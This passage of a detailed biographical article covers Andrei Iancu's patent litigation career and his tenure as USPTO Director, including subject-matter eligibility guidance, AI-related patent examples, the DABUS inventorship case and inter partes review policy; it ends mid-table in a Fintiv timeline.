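# Andrei Iancu: engineer, patent litigator and Director of the US Patent and Trademark Office

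## Engineering training and patent practice, 1985–2018

Andrei Iancu is an American patent lawyer and former aerospace engineer who directed the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) from February 2018 to January 2021. Before that, he practiced patent law in Los Angeles for about two decades, mostly at the law firm Irell & Manella, where he represented both patent owners and companies accused of infringement.

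### Patents, claims and the patent office

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time, usually twenty years from the date of the application. In exchange, the owner must publish how the invention works. Most of the document is that description, but the claims, the numbered sentences at the end, define the legal right. Each claim lists the parts or steps that make up the invention. Some claims stand alone, while dependent claims include everything in an earlier claim and add a detail, which makes them narrower.

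A company infringes a claim when its product or process contains every item on the claim's list. A defendant whose product matches the claim still wins if it can show that the claim is invalid, meaning that the USPTO should not have granted it. This is hard to do in court, because the law presumes that a granted patent is valid and the challenger needs clear and convincing evidence to the contrary.

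A patent claim can fail because somebody did the same thing earlier, because the step from earlier work was obvious, or because the patent describes the invention badly. Section 101 of the Patent Act sets a more basic requirement, which lawyers call eligibility, that the invention be the kind of thing patents cover. The statute covers any new and useful process, machine, manufacture or composition of matter, but the Supreme Court has long excluded laws of nature, natural phenomena and abstract ideas. The Court has said, for example, that Einstein could not have patented E = mc². Judge Susan Illston (2013) repeated that example in *Ariosa Diagnostics, Inc v. Sequenom, Inc*, when she ruled for a client of Iancu's firm. Because every invention uses some law of nature, courts have to decide how much an inventor must add to one for the result to be eligible.

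Examiners at the USPTO, part of the Department of Commerce, decide whether to grant a patent. Applicants they refuse can appeal to the office's own tribunal, the Patent Trial and Appeal Board (PTAB). Since 2012 the board has also run inter partes review (IPR), in which anyone except the patent's owner can ask it to cancel claims already granted. Challengers can argue only that the claims were not new or were obvious, and can rely only on earlier patents and publications, so they cannot use IPR to challenge a patent under section 101.

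### From satellites to patent law

According to the *Questionnaire for Non-Judicial Nominees* he completed for the Senate Judiciary Committee in 2017, Iancu entered the engineering school of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) in 1985. He earned a bachelor's degree in aerospace engineering in 1989 and a master's in mechanical engineering in 1990. By then he was already working at Hughes Aircraft, a satellite maker that had given him a fellowship for the master's. He stayed there until 1993 and won a company prize for innovation.

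At Hughes, Iancu worked on antennas. A television satellite has to cover a country while wasting as little signal as possible on the surrounding sea, but an ordinary parabolic dish with a single transmitter, or feed horn, produces a narrow round beam. Engineers used to match the country's outline by putting a cluster of feed horns in front of the dish, each with its own small beam, and sharing power among them through a network of metal guides. A shaped reflector instead has gentle bumps and hollows in its surface, calculated so that the signal from one horn reflects in the required outline. This removes the cluster and most of the network, so the satellite carries less weight into orbit. In an interview with his old school, UCLA Samueli's *Triple-Bruin Andrei Iancu is Under Secretary of Commerce for Intellectual Property* (2020), he described helping to create what he called a "brand-new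 type" of shaped reflector for direct broadcasting, with a much lighter payload.

He told the same interviewer that he left engineering because he wanted broader exposure to business and law. He earned his law degree from UCLA in 1996.

According to the questionnaire, Iancu was an associate from 1996 to 1998 at Lyon & Lyon, a Los Angeles firm, since closed, where he had worked for two summers as a student. He joined Irell & Manella only in 1999. Other accounts often have him going straight to Irell. Senator Chuck Grassley, for example, told the Senate in 2018 that Iancu had practised there since 1996 (Congressional Record, *Executive Calendar*, 2018). The questionnaire is better evidence because Iancu himself listed his employers and dates in it.

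About 75% of Iancu's practice was in the federal courts and the rest was before administrative agencies. He had tried roughly ten cases to a decision as one of the lead lawyers, about a third of them before juries, and none of his cases had reached the Supreme Court. His clients worked in fields including genetic testing, telephony and video games. He was on the team that advised BlackBerry on its $777 million share in a consortium that bought some 4,000 patents and applications from the bankrupt telecoms company Nortel. He did very little aerospace work until late in his practice, when he had a case about aeroplane toilets.

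He wrote steadily through these years, nearly always with co-authors. A 2008 article in the *Journal of the Patent and Trademark Office Society* examined an old way of drafting software patents, in which the applicant claims a disk or other medium containing the program, so that the claim covers a physical object. According to *Andrei Iancu submits questionnaire to Senate, more info on USPTO Director nominee*, on the patent law news and commentary site IPWatchdog, the article argued that such claims might well satisfy section 101 but then fail as old or obvious. The article concluded that Congress would have to act to save software patents, "if that is deemed desirable", and it won the journal's annual award.

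Iancu was cautious about IPR. A 2012 article described the new procedure's features as ranging from helpful to "arguably detrimental" and left judgment of the procedure for later. Another, from 2016, addressed claims too vague for anyone to say what they cover. The board cannot compare such claims with earlier work, but it also cannot cancel them for vagueness in IPR. Iancu and his two co-authors proposed that the board ask both sides to argue the point and then issue a final decision that the loser could appeal.

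From 2011 to 2017 he taught patent law at UCLA with one of his law partners, first as an advanced seminar and in the last year as an introductory course. He was also Irell's managing partner for his last six years there before he joined the government. The firm appointed him to the post twice, the most its rules allow. As managing partner he set up a new pro bono programme in 2012, with requirements for each lawyer and a committee to assign the work, and Iancu reported that the firm's pro bono commitment tripled. He also took pro bono cases himself. In one, he represented low-income clients whom a bank had sued after they fell behind on car payments, and a California appeals court held their contract void for fraud.

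### TiVo v. EchoStar

Irell's best-known client in this period was a patent owner. TiVo sold the first successful digital video recorder, a box that lets viewers pause or rewind a programme while it is still on air, and it held a patent on what it called "time-warp" technology. In 2004 it sued the satellite broadcaster EchoStar in the Eastern District of Texas for infringing that patent. (Plaintiffs favoured the district so much that Iancu later co-wrote an article on why. It found little evidence that the juries were the main attraction, and pointed instead to how many cases there actually got to trial.)

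The jury heard two weeks of testimony in Marshall and deliberated for two and a quarter hours, according to Irell & Manella's *$74 Million Patent Infringement Verdict for DVR Market Leader TiVo* (2006). It found that EchoStar had wilfully infringed and awarded TiVo $73,991,964, a little under half for lost profits and the rest as a royalty. The judge then ordered EchoStar to stop infringing.

EchoStar appealed to the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals from across the country. The appeal involved two families of EchoStar recorders and four patent claims, two of which the parties called "hardware" claims and two "software" claims. In *TiVo, Inc. v. EchoStar Communications Corporation* (2008), Judge William Bryson examined the claims' wording almost phrase by phrase.

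The hardware claims described a machine that takes in a digital television stream, separates it into video and audio, stores both, and later reassembles them into one stream. TiVo argued that a machine "separates" video and audio if it stores them together but keeps an index of where each is. The court disagreed, holding that the claims required two distinct areas of memory. EchoStar's "Broadcom" recorders kept only an index, so they did not infringe. Its "50X" recorders used two areas of memory but reassembled the video and audio into two streams instead of one. Because each type of recorder lacked one required element, the court reversed the verdict on the hardware claims.

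TiVo won on the software claims. These described a program made of "objects" that pass data to one another, and EchoStar wanted to limit the word to programs in object-oriented languages such as C++. Bryson accepted TiVo's broader definition, "a collection of data and operations", because the patent did not require a particular style of programming. Under that definition, all the recorders infringed. The jury had not tied its award to particular claims, so TiVo kept the entire $74 million.

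The case continued because EchoStar changed its software, said that the modified recorders no longer infringed, and carried on. TiVo asked the trial judge to hold EchoStar in contempt. After almost a year of proceedings, he did so on two grounds: the modified recorders still infringed, and EchoStar had disobeyed the part of the order requiring it to disable recorders already in customers' homes. EchoStar replied that the order was vague and too broad. IPWatchdog's *TiVo, DISH and EchoStar, The $500 Million Patent Settlement* considered this objection probably right but useless, since EchoStar had neither appealed the order nor asked the judge to clarify it. In April 2011 the full Federal Circuit also held the failure to appeal against EchoStar. It upheld the contempt finding on disablement, with an award of about $90 million, and sent the infringement finding back for the judge to reconsider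 under a revised test, based on how far the redesigned product differed from the one already found to infringe.

Twelve days later the parties settled. EchoStar and its sister company DISH Network agreed to pay $500 million, with $300 million upfront and the rest in six annual instalments, and received a licence for the rest of the patent's term. Irell & Manella's *Irell Secures $490M for TiVo* puts TiVo's total recovery from EchoStar above $600 million, and its recoveries from all defendants through the firm at $1.6 billion.

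Iancu represented TiVo, as press reports said when he became a nominee, but as one member of a large team that other people led. Morgan Chu led the trial team. The firm's notice of the verdict names one other Irell lawyer at the trial, Ben Yorks, and does not mention Iancu. Seth Waxman, a lawyer from another firm, argued the 2008 appeal for TiVo. The opinion lists Iancu as "of counsel on the brief" beside Chu and two Irell colleagues, which means he helped with the written argument.

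### Ariosa v. Sequenom

In the other case that followed him to Washington, his side tried to invalidate a patent. Until the late 1990s, reliable genetic testing of a fetus required putting a needle or tube into the womb, which carried some risk to the pregnancy. Researchers looking for a safer method searched for fetal cells in the mother's blood and threw away the plasma, the liquid in which the cells float. In 1996 and 1997, Dennis Lo and James Wainscoat found that the plasma contains fragments of the fetus's DNA outside any cell. If the mother's plasma contains a stretch of DNA that the father has and she lacks, it must come from the fetus, so a laboratory can learn something about the child from an ordinary blood sample.

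They obtained a US patent in 2001, and the company Sequenom held the exclusive licence. Claim 1 covered a method of amplifying paternally inherited DNA from the mother's plasma or serum (copying it until there is enough to measure) and then detecting it. The patent did not claim the DNA itself. Ariosa Diagnostics sold a competing blood test, Harmony. After receiving threatening letters from Sequenom, Ariosa sued first, in December 2011, for a declaration that it did not infringe. Sequenom countersued and tried unsuccessfully to get Harmony taken off the market during the case.

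The Supreme Court changed the law in 2012 with *Mayo v. Prometheus*, a case about a method of setting a drug's dose by measuring its breakdown products in the patient's blood. The Court struck the patent down and set out a two-step test. A judge first asks whether the claim is directed to a law of nature, a natural phenomenon or an abstract idea. If it is, the judge examines the claim's other elements, individually and in combination, for an "inventive concept" that makes the patent significantly more than a patent on the law or phenomenon itself. Routine and conventional steps do not qualify as an inventive concept.

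In October 2013 Illston applied the test and held the claims invalid. Both sides agreed that fetal DNA in plasma is a natural phenomenon, so the claims' validity depended on the remaining steps, and Sequenom's lawyer had conceded at the hearing that each element of the claim was either natural or conventional. Sequenom answered that nobody had combined the elements this way before because nobody thought there was anything in the plasma to find. Illston relied on *Parker v. Flook* (1978), in which the Supreme Court refused a patent on a method for updating alarm settings in chemical plants. The applicant in that case was also the first to use his formula for the purpose, and the formula was the only new thing in the claim. She wrote that Lo and Wainscoat could have patented a new way of amplifying DNA if they had invented one during their search.

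The Federal Circuit affirmed in June 2015, in an opinion that Sequenom (2015) attached to its petition for a rehearing. The judges held that the claimed method "begins and ends with a natural phenomenon". For the second step, they relied on the patent's own instructions to prepare the plasma and copy the DNA by standard techniques. Sequenom also argued that the patent left other uses of fetal DNA open to everyone. The court answered that a claim that ties up an entire phenomenon is suspect, but that leaving some of it free does not by itself make a claim eligible.

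Judge Richard Linn wrote that he joined the ruling only because *Mayo* bound him. He thought the invention deserved a patent. Doctors in *Mayo* had already been giving the drug, measuring the blood and adjusting the dose before the patent, whereas no one had been testing plasma for fetal DNA. This distinction is the strongest objection to the ruling, and the majority did not really answer it. The majority agreed that the two scientists had revolutionised prenatal care but held that this was not enough to make their invention patentable.

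David Gindler of Irell argued the appeal for Ariosa. The court lists Iancu among the company's other lawyers, both in June and when Sequenom asked all the active judges to rehear the case. Irell & Manella's *Ariosa Win Upheld by Federal Circuit* (2015) names two other lawyers but not Gindler or Iancu, which is a reason not to infer much from Iancu's absence from the firm's notice of the TiVo verdict.

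Novartis, the main biotechnology and drug industry trade associations and 23 law professors were among those who filed briefs on the rehearing request. The court refused it in December 2015, and the separate opinions in the Federal Circuit's *Ariosa Diagnostics, Inc. v. Sequenom, Inc* (2015) show that some judges were uneasy. Alan Lourie, with Kimberly Moore, thought the claims might be too broad or too vague but that section 101 was the wrong reason to reject them, and saw "some truth" in talk of a crisis in medical innovation. Timothy Dyk defended *Mayo* in general. He would have let a newly discovered law of nature count as the inventive concept if the claim was narrow and the inventor had put it into practice, but he thought Sequenom's claims were too broad even for that. Only Pauline Newman dissented, because she did not believe the Supreme Court's decisions required this outcome.

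Sequenom (2016) asked the Supreme Court to hear the case and pointed out that the European Patent Office had upheld the same invention. It also cited an IPR brought by its opponents, in which the board had cancelled claim 1 in the light of an earlier Russian paper but upheld claim 21, which used the method to make a diagnosis. The board therefore considered claim 21 new and not obvious, yet it was still ineligible in court. Sequenom warned that research on vaccines and cancer tests would suffer, but it had been much calmer about its own prospects. GenomeWeb (2016) quotes a company statement that the June ruling would have "little business impact", partly because Sequenom had agreed to pool patents with its rival Illumina. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2016.

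When Iancu became the nominee for Director a year later, IPWatchdog predicted that some patent owners would welcome him because of TiVo, but that he would have trouble with the biotechnology industry because of Ariosa, in which he had helped invalidate a celebrated diagnostic patent.

The case is weak evidence of his own opinions, though. Ariosa hired his firm to defend a product, and the firm's lawyers made an argument that even Linn thought *Mayo* required him to accept. The same firm had spent years defending a patent for TiVo, and the questionnaire describes a practice split between patent owners and accused infringers from the start. He spoke publicly on eligibility during the litigation, including in a 2014 talk to Orange County lawyers titled "Patentable Subject Matter: Something More Than Just a Phenomenon". In the summaries of his articles, the 2008 line about software is the closest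 to a policy view, and there he left it to Congress to decide whether the patents were worth saving.

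## Patent office Director: which inventions can be patented, and artificial intelligence

President Donald Trump nominated Iancu as Director in August 2017. The Senate Judiciary Committee questioned him on 29 November and approved him by voice vote the next month. The Senate confirmed him 94–0 on 5 February 2018, as the Congressional Record shows. He took office three days later and stayed until the administration ended on 20 January 2021. The agency he ran had more than 12,000 employees and an annual budget of over $3 billion, according to *Andrei Iancu*, an official Department of Commerce biography.

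Several senators asked for his views on section 101. In *Senator Grassley's Written Questions for Andrei Iancu*, he said that recent Supreme Court decisions had "introduced a degree of uncertainty" into the law, but he did not say that they were wrong. He promised to update the office's guidance as the courts worked through the decisions. Grassley also asked what part the Director should play in deciding what is eligible. Iancu answered that the Director's first duty was to see that the office followed the law, including the principles set by the courts. The office could also clarify the law and advise Congress if Congress wanted to change it.

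### The 2019 eligibility guidance

Most of the uncertainty concerned abstract ideas. In *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), the Supreme Court applied the two-step test from *Mayo* to a computerised method that used a middleman to reduce the risk that one side of a trade would fail to pay. It held that the method was an abstract idea carried out on an ordinary computer. The Court did not define "abstract idea", so the Federal Circuit judged each new claim by comparing it with claims from earlier cases. Examiners did the same, using a reference sheet that listed the decisions.

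By the end of 2018 the office considered this impractical. It pointed out in the USPTO's *2019 Revised Patent Subject Matter Eligibility Guidance* (2019) that the list of decisions kept growing and that judges had called similar inventions abstract in one case and not in another. More than 8,500 examiners and administrative judges had to apply those decisions, and an applicant's result could depend on which of them read the application. Iancu had described his planned approach in a speech to patent owners in September 2018, and he signed the guidance. It took effect on 7 January 2019 and covered both pending and new applications.

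The guidance gave examiners a fixed series of questions:

1. Is the invention a process, machine, manufacture or composition of matter, as the statute requires? If not, it is ineligible.
2. Does the claim recite a law of nature, a natural phenomenon or an abstract idea? The office sorted abstract ideas into three groups. These are mathematical concepts, certain methods of organising human activity (such as hedging, contracts and advertising), and mental processes, meaning things a person can do in the mind. A claim that recites no exception is eligible. An examiner who wants to treat something outside the three groups as an abstract idea needs a senior manager's approval to reject the claim.
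3. If the claim does recite an exception, does the claim as a whole integrate it into a practical application? If so, it is eligible.
4. If it does not, do the other elements add an inventive concept? Only a claim that fails here too is rejected.

The third question made the biggest difference. A claim can pass it by improving how a computer or another technology works, using a natural law to treat a particular disease, or tying the idea to a particular machine. It cannot pass just by adding an instruction to run the idea on a computer, collecting the data the idea needs, or confining the idea to one industry. At this stage, examiners must give weight to every element of the claim, even the routine ones, and they do not consider whether an element is conventional until the fourth question. This approach favors applicants more than the reasoning in *Ariosa* did, where the court discounted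 the laboratory steps because they were standard.

### A machine-learning claim, step by step

The USPTO's *July 2024 Subject Matter Eligibility Examples* (2024) apply the same questions to hypothetical patent claims about artificial intelligence. The office wrote these examples after Iancu left, but they illustrate his procedure.

One claim covers a method of finding anomalies with a neural network, a program that learns patterns from data. A computer receives continuous data and converts it into discrete values. It then trains the network on these values by backpropagation and gradient descent, the standard calculations for adjusting a network's internal weights to reduce its errors. The trained network detects anomalies in a set of data, analyses them and outputs the results.

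The method is a process, so it passes the first question, but it recites abstract ideas. A person could round off data or notice an odd value mentally, and backpropagation and gradient descent are mathematical calculations. The rest of the claim consists of a generic computer, the receipt and output of data, and the words "using the trained ANN" (artificial neural network). Anyone using the idea would have to receive and output data, and the claim states the network's desired outcome but not how the network reaches it. The claim therefore lacks a practical application. It also lacks an inventive concept, because sending and receiving data is routine, so the examiner rejects it.

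A second claim uses the same training to look for malicious packets in network traffic. The system then automatically finds the address they came from, drops the packets and blocks further traffic from that address. This claim also recites mathematics and mental processes, but it passes the third question because its last steps carry out an improvement. According to the patent application, older systems could only alert an administrator. The examiner therefore does not have to ask whether those steps are conventional.

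The office was more generous in an example it issued with the 2019 guidance. IPWatchdog's *How the EPO and USPTO Guidance Will Help Shape the Examination* (2019) reproduces it as Example 39, a method of training a neural network to detect faces. The computer alters a set of face images, trains the network on them and on pictures of other things, then retrains it on the pictures it mistook for faces. The office held that this claim recited no abstract idea, because it mentioned training but none of the mathematics involved. The patent lawyer Michael Borella (2019) found similar reasoning "rather surprising" in a companion example, where the claim expressly included generating a normally distributed random value.

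Some practitioners have found Example 39 less useful against rejections since the office published the 2024 examples. IPWatchdog's *IPWensdays* (2025) argued that the two sets do not conflict. The difference in wording explains the different results, but it awkwardly means that an applicant who names the training algorithm faces an extra obstacle that one who writes only "training" may avoid.

### The effect on examiners

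In April 2020 the office's chief economist, Andrew Toole, and his colleague Nicholas Pairolero published *Adjusting to Alice*, a study of how *Alice* and the later guidance had affected examination. They compared 33 technology classes in which litigants had challenged patents as abstract ideas, which accounted for a third of the applications, with 382 classes that did not appear in the eligibility cases the office tracked. If rejections changed more in the first group than in the second, they attributed the difference to the ruling or the guidance. To keep applicants' redrafting from distorting the results, they counted only the examiner's first response to each application, before any negotiation, and only applications filed before the change under study.

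Before *Alice*, about 21% of first responses in the affected group included an eligibility rejection, compared with 5% in the other group. In the 18 months after the decision, the likelihood of such a rejection rose by 31% in the affected technologies. A year after the 2019 guidance, the likelihood had fallen by 25%. Toole and Pairolero measured uncertainty by how widely rejection rates varied among examiners in the same field. This variation increased by 26% after *Alice* and fell by 44% in the year after the guidance.

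In April 2018, after the Federal Circuit's ruling in *Berkheimer v. HP*, the office had already told examiners to support with evidence any finding that part of a claim was conventional. The economists estimated that this memorandum lowered the likelihood of a rejection by 1.6 percentage points, compared with 11.6 points for the 2019 guidance. According to the USPTO's summary of *Adjusting to Alice* (2020), the memorandum had no distinct effect on variation between examiners.

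Iancu called the 44% fall "remarkable" in the USPTO press release and said it confirmed what examiners and applicants had been telling the office. The comparison between technologies is good evidence that the guidance changed examiners' behaviour. The 44% figure is harder to interpret, because rejection rates have less room to differ when examiners reject few applications, so some of the fall in variation may follow from the fall in rejections. The economists also had less information about each application when they studied the guidance than when they studied *Alice*, and could not adjust for how broad or abstract its claims were. The office's *Quarterly newsletter from the Office of the Chief Economist* later announced that the *Alice* estimates had appeared in the *Journal of Economics & Management Strategy*.

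### Can the office change what is eligible?

The study could not show whether the examiners' decisions were now correct. IPWatchdog's *A Look at the Data* (2020) raised the question of what the results meant if the Federal Circuit and the Supreme Court did not support the Director's efforts. The office can tell its examiners how to interpret court decisions, but it cannot overrule the courts. If it grants a patent on something the courts consider an abstract idea, the owner may lose the patent the first time a competitor challenges it in a lawsuit.

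The Federal Circuit had by then refused to defer to the office. In *Cleveland Clinic v. True Health* (April 2019), a case about a blood test for heart disease, the patent owner relied on an example from earlier guidance. The judges said they respected the office's expertise but "are not bound by its guidance", as Foley & Lardner's *New Patent Subject Matter Eligibility Updates Seeks Examination Predictability* (2019) reports. A year later, the day after the office released its economists' study, the court decided *In re Rudy*, about a method of choosing the colour of a fishing hook. The court agreed with the inventor that the 2019 guidance was not the law, but held his claims ineligible under the courts' own test.

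The notice Iancu signed states that the guidance lacks the force of law and that an applicant cannot appeal merely because an examiner failed to follow it. The best argument for the guidance is that thousands of examiners have to decide on applications every day and cannot wait for judges to agree on a definition. A rule they can all apply, drawn from existing decisions, is better than leaving each examiner to choose a precedent.

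That argument justifies having a rule, but it does not show that this rule drew the line in the right place. Wrongful rejections are also easier to correct than wrongful grants. An applicant whom the office wrongly rejects can appeal to the board and then to the Federal Circuit. Nobody appeals when the office wrongly grants a patent, and competitors cannot raise section 101 in an IPR, so the mistake may stand until the owner sues someone.

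### The framework since 2021

Later Directors kept Iancu's framework, and the office wrote it into the manual that examiners use. In July 2024, in response to an executive order by President Joe Biden, the office added the *2024 Guidance Update on Patent Subject Matter Eligibility, Including on Artificial Intelligence*, with the new examples. Its more recent changes have been to how examiners apply the questions to AI.

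In August 2025 a deputy commissioner, Charles Kim, sent software examiners a memorandum that Greenberg Traurig's *AI Patent Outlook for 2026* lists among the year's main developments. Kim reminded them not to call something a mental process if no human mind could practically do it, and not to reject a claim in doubtful cases. The following month a review panel led by John Squires, the current Director, decided *Ex parte Desjardins*. The applicant had claimed a way of training a model on a new task without losing its skill at earlier ones, and a panel of the board had rejected the claim as mathematics. Squires's panel agreed that the claim recited mathematics but found a practical application, because the method improved how the model itself worked. The claim therefore passed the step that Iancu's guidance had added, although the panel left a separate rejection for obviousness in place.

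Squires made the decision binding within the office that November, according to IPWatchdog's *USPTO Pushes Broad Approach to Eligibility Following Squires Memo, Desjardins Decision* (2025), and in December the USPTO (2025) announced that it was adding the decision to the manual. The office has also encouraged applicants to file sworn evidence that their inventions are eligible, such as an expert's explanation of a technical improvement. Squires issued the latest version of that advice in April 2026, as Rogitz (2026) describes in *USPTO Updates Its SMED Guidance*. By February 2026, the office was more favourable to AI inventions than it had been in years, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Patent Eligibility Has Shifted With One Machine-Learning Case* (2026).

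Whatever consistency Iancu's guidance brought in its first year, practitioners did not regard the problem as solved. Seven years after the guidance, Keane and Sigmon (2026) wrote in *Patent Eligibility Bulletin* that eligibility had felt like "a moving target" in recent years and that results at the office had often depended largely on the examiner.

The courts have not followed the office either. In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (April 2025), the Federal Circuit held that applying ordinary machine learning to a new kind of data is not eligible for a patent. The ruling is compatible with *Desjardins* because it left room for improvements to machine learning itself, but it threatens the many patents that use a standard model for a new purpose. The Federal Circuit also still upholds the office's eligibility rejections. *Federal Circuit Affirms Section 101 Rejection of Pro Se Applicant's Bartering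 Method* (Esfandiari, 2026) reports a decision from October 2026 on a computerised method of bartering groceries for silver and gold. On 16 November the Supreme Court declined to hear two more appeals about computer-related inventions (Brachmann, 2026, *SCOTUS Denies Two Petitions Challenging Federal Circuit's Section 101 Analysis*).

### Consultations and reports on AI

Under Iancu the office also began to consider whether patent law as a whole was ready for AI. He spoke at its conference on AI and intellectual property policy in January 2019. That August the office asked the public twelve questions about patents, including whether a machine could contribute to an invention and whether anyone other than a human, or a company to which a human had transferred the rights, should be able to own the result. A second set of questions, in October, covered copyright, trademarks, trade secrets and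 data.

The office received about 200 responses and summarised them in October 2020 in *Public Views on Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property Policy*. Most respondents thought that the AI of the time could not invent anything without human involvement, and most considered existing law broadly adequate. They were divided on whether new kinds of rights, such as rights in data, would be useful. The report did not propose a change in the law.

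Later that month the office's economists published *Inventing AI*, for which they had trained software to recognise AI in the text of patent documents. They found that annual applications involving AI had risen from about 30,000 in 2002 to more than 60,000 in 2018, and from 9% to nearly 16% of all applications. Their broad definition of AI included computer vision, speech recognition, planning systems and specialised hardware, so the figures reflect the spread of AI techniques through many industries more than the output of AI companies.

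### DABUS and the meaning of "inventor"

While the office was collecting opinions, it had a real case to decide. In July 2019 Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist from Missouri, applied for patents on a food container and a flashing emergency light. He named DABUS, an AI system he had built, as the inventor and said it had come up with both ideas by itself. He then signed the required statement on the machine's behalf, as well as a document transferring its rights to him.

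The office told Thaler that he had not named a valid inventor. He petitioned against this notice, lost, and asked the office to reconsider. It issued its final refusal in April 2020. Robert Bahr, the deputy commissioner for examination policy, signed that decision. Thaler's later lawsuit named Iancu as the defendant because he headed the agency.

Bahr relied on the wording of the Patent Act. The Act defines an inventor as "the individual" who invented or discovered the subject matter, and it requires each inventor to swear an oath as a "person" who believes "himself or herself" to be the original inventor. The Federal Circuit had also held that companies and states cannot be inventors, because inventing requires conception, the forming of a complete idea in somebody's mind. Thaler argued that recognising machines would encourage people to build inventive ones and would stop humans from taking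 credit for work they had not done. Bahr replied that such arguments could not override the statute.

A federal judge in Virginia upheld the refusal in 2021, and the Federal Circuit affirmed in August 2022 in *Thaler v. Vidal*, by then named after Iancu's successor, Kathi Vidal. Judge Leonard Stark wrote that "individual" ordinarily means a human being and that the Supreme Court had read the word that way in another statute. He added that Congress could have written "itself" beside "himself or herself" if it had wanted to include machines. Thaler pointed out that section 101 offers patents to "whoever" invents, a word that covers companies elsewhere in the Act. Stark answered that section 101 also subjects patents to the Act's other requirements, including the definition of an inventor. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2023.

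None of these rulings decided whether DABUS had invented anything, because the office and the courts assumed Thaler's account was true. Stark also expressly set aside the far more common case of inventions that people make with the help of AI.

In February 2024, under Vidal, the office issued guidance on AI-assisted inventions that required at least one human to have contributed significantly to every claim, using the courts' test for joint inventors. A person who gave an AI system a problem and recognised that its answer was useful would not qualify as an inventor, but one who designed a prompt to draw out a particular solution might. Squires withdrew that guidance in November 2025. The office now treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment or a database, and asks only whether a human conceived the invention. It uses the test for joint inventors only when more than one human was involved.

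An applicant still cannot name an AI system as an inventor, so the result in Thaler's case would be the same today. It is harder to decide whether a person who asks an AI system for a solution and receives a complete one is an inventor. The current guidance removes the separate test for that person's contribution, but the person must still have formed a definite idea of the finished invention. The office ordinarily presumes that the people named on an application are its true inventors.

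## Patent office Director: challenges to granted patents and other policies

Iancu's eligibility guidance applied to patent applications. He also changed how the office handled challenges to granted patents. Most of these challenges are inter partes reviews (IPRs).

Fighting a patent lawsuit to a final judgment typically takes several years and costs over a million dollars in legal fees, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Patent Trial and Appeal Board and Inter Partes Review* (2024). An IPR usually costs hundreds of thousands, and the board normally has to finish within a year of opening it. The challenger only has to show that a claim is more likely than not invalid, which is a lower standard than in court. Companies that are often sued over patents value the procedure for these reasons, but some patent owners call the board a "death squad".

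Challengers had filed more than 7,000 petitions by the time the Senate considered Iancu's nomination. In a written exchange with Grassley, Iancu said that IPR had improved the patent system to the extent that it removed claims the office should never have granted. He also passed on complaints that challengers used it against valid patents and that the proceedings were slanted against owners. He named four areas to examine: how owners amend claims during a review, how the board interprets claims, how it decides whether to open a review, and how it conducts hearings. At Grassley's request, he promised not to undermine Congress's aim of a faster and cheaper alternative to court.

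In written answers that the USPTO (2018) sent to the same committee that June, Iancu said the office was already rewriting its standard for interpreting claims and was considering changes in the other three areas on the list. His policies on claim interpretation and on whether to open a review became the most contested parts of his record.

### How the board reads claims

Until 2018 the board gave each claim its "broadest reasonable interpretation", as examiners do when reviewing applications. Courts follow the standard the Federal Circuit set out in *Phillips v. AWH* (2005). They give the words the ordinary meaning they would have had to a skilled person in the field at the time of the invention, in light of the rest of the patent and the applicant's correspondence with the office. The result is usually a narrower reading of the claim.

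A narrower reading can save a patent because the claim then covers less of what already existed. For example, a claim might describe a bottle with a "sealed" cap, when somebody had earlier sold a bottle whose cap kept out dust but not water. If "sealed" can mean closed against dust, the old bottle has everything in the claim, so the claim is not new. If it means watertight, the claim survives, but the owner can no longer win an infringement suit against a rival whose caps are only dustproof.

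Under the two standards, a patent owner could get the worse reading both times. The board might cancel the claim because of the dustproof bottle, while a court would not let the owner stop anyone from selling one. The USPTO's *Changes to the Claim Construction Standard for Interpreting Claims in Trial Proceedings* (2018) gave this mismatch as one reason to adopt the court standard. It also cited research showing that 86.8% of the patents in these proceedings had also been in federal litigation, and argued that a patent's scope should not depend on which body interpreted it.

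The Supreme Court had held in 2016 that Congress left the choice of standard to the office, so Iancu could change it by regulation. The office published a proposal in May 2018 and received 374 comments, mostly in favour. The final rule also requires the board to consider an earlier court interpretation of the same term if a party files it in time. The office first proposed to apply the new standard to pending cases but limited the final rule to petitions filed on or after 13 November, as the law firm Wiley explained in *PTAB Moves to Phillips Claim Construction Standard* (2018).

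The rule removed a difference in how the board and the courts interpreted patent claims, which was hard to defend when the same two companies were usually arguing about the same patent in both places. The board and a court can still disagree about what a particular word means, and the board can still cancel a claim on evidence that would not satisfy a court.

### The Precedential Opinion Panel

Grassley had also complained that the board had issued fewer than ten precedential IPR decisions out of thousands. A precedential decision binds every later panel. Without one, a challenger's chances could depend on which three judges heard the case.

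The old procedure helps explain the shortage. Doug Pearson wrote on the PTAB Litigation Blog that making a decision precedential required a nomination, a majority vote of a board with more than 270 judges, and the Director's approval. In September 2018 Iancu replaced the vote with a Precedential Opinion Panel, typically made up of the Director, the Commissioner for Patents and the board's chief judge. According to the American Intellectual Property Law Association's notice *PTAB Creates Precedential Opinion Panel (POP)* (2018), the panel could rehear exceptionally important cases and advise the Director on which existing decisions to make binding.

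The Director could now set policy for the whole board by designating a decision he agreed with as precedential. The office had asked the public for comment before it changed the standard for interpreting claims, but it made its next major change, on when to refuse a review, by making two decisions precedential.

### NHK Spring and Fintiv

The board may open an IPR only if the challenger has a reasonable likelihood of defeating at least one claim. Even then, section 314(a) of the Patent Act lets the Director refuse, and the board's judges exercise that power on the Director's behalf. Before Iancu arrived, they used it mainly against challengers who filed repeated petitions against the same patent. In June 2018 he told the Senate that the office was considering whether other circumstances should also justify refusal.

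That September, in *NHK Spring v. Intri-Plex*, a panel refused a review because the office had already considered the same earlier work and a court was due to finish a trial on the same arguments before the board could decide. The office made the decision precedential in May 2019.

The second decision came from a dispute between Apple and Fintiv, which owned a patent on managing payment cards in a phone's digital wallet. In an order of March 2020, which became precedential that May, Judge Fink (2020), in *Apple Inc. v. Fintiv, Inc*, drew six factors from the board's earlier cases:

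1. Has the court paused its own case, or would it probably do so if the board opened a review?
2. How close is the trial date to the deadline for the board's final decision?
3. How much work have the court and the parties already done?
4. How far do the arguments in the petition and the court case overlap?
5. Is the challenger also the defendant in court?
6. Do other circumstances matter, including the strength of the challenge?

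No single factor decides the result. The dates in Apple's own case show how they work together.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 January 2019 | Fintiv serves its Texas lawsuit on Apple, which then has a year to request an IPR |
| 20 May 2019 | Fintiv tells Apple which claims it is relying on |
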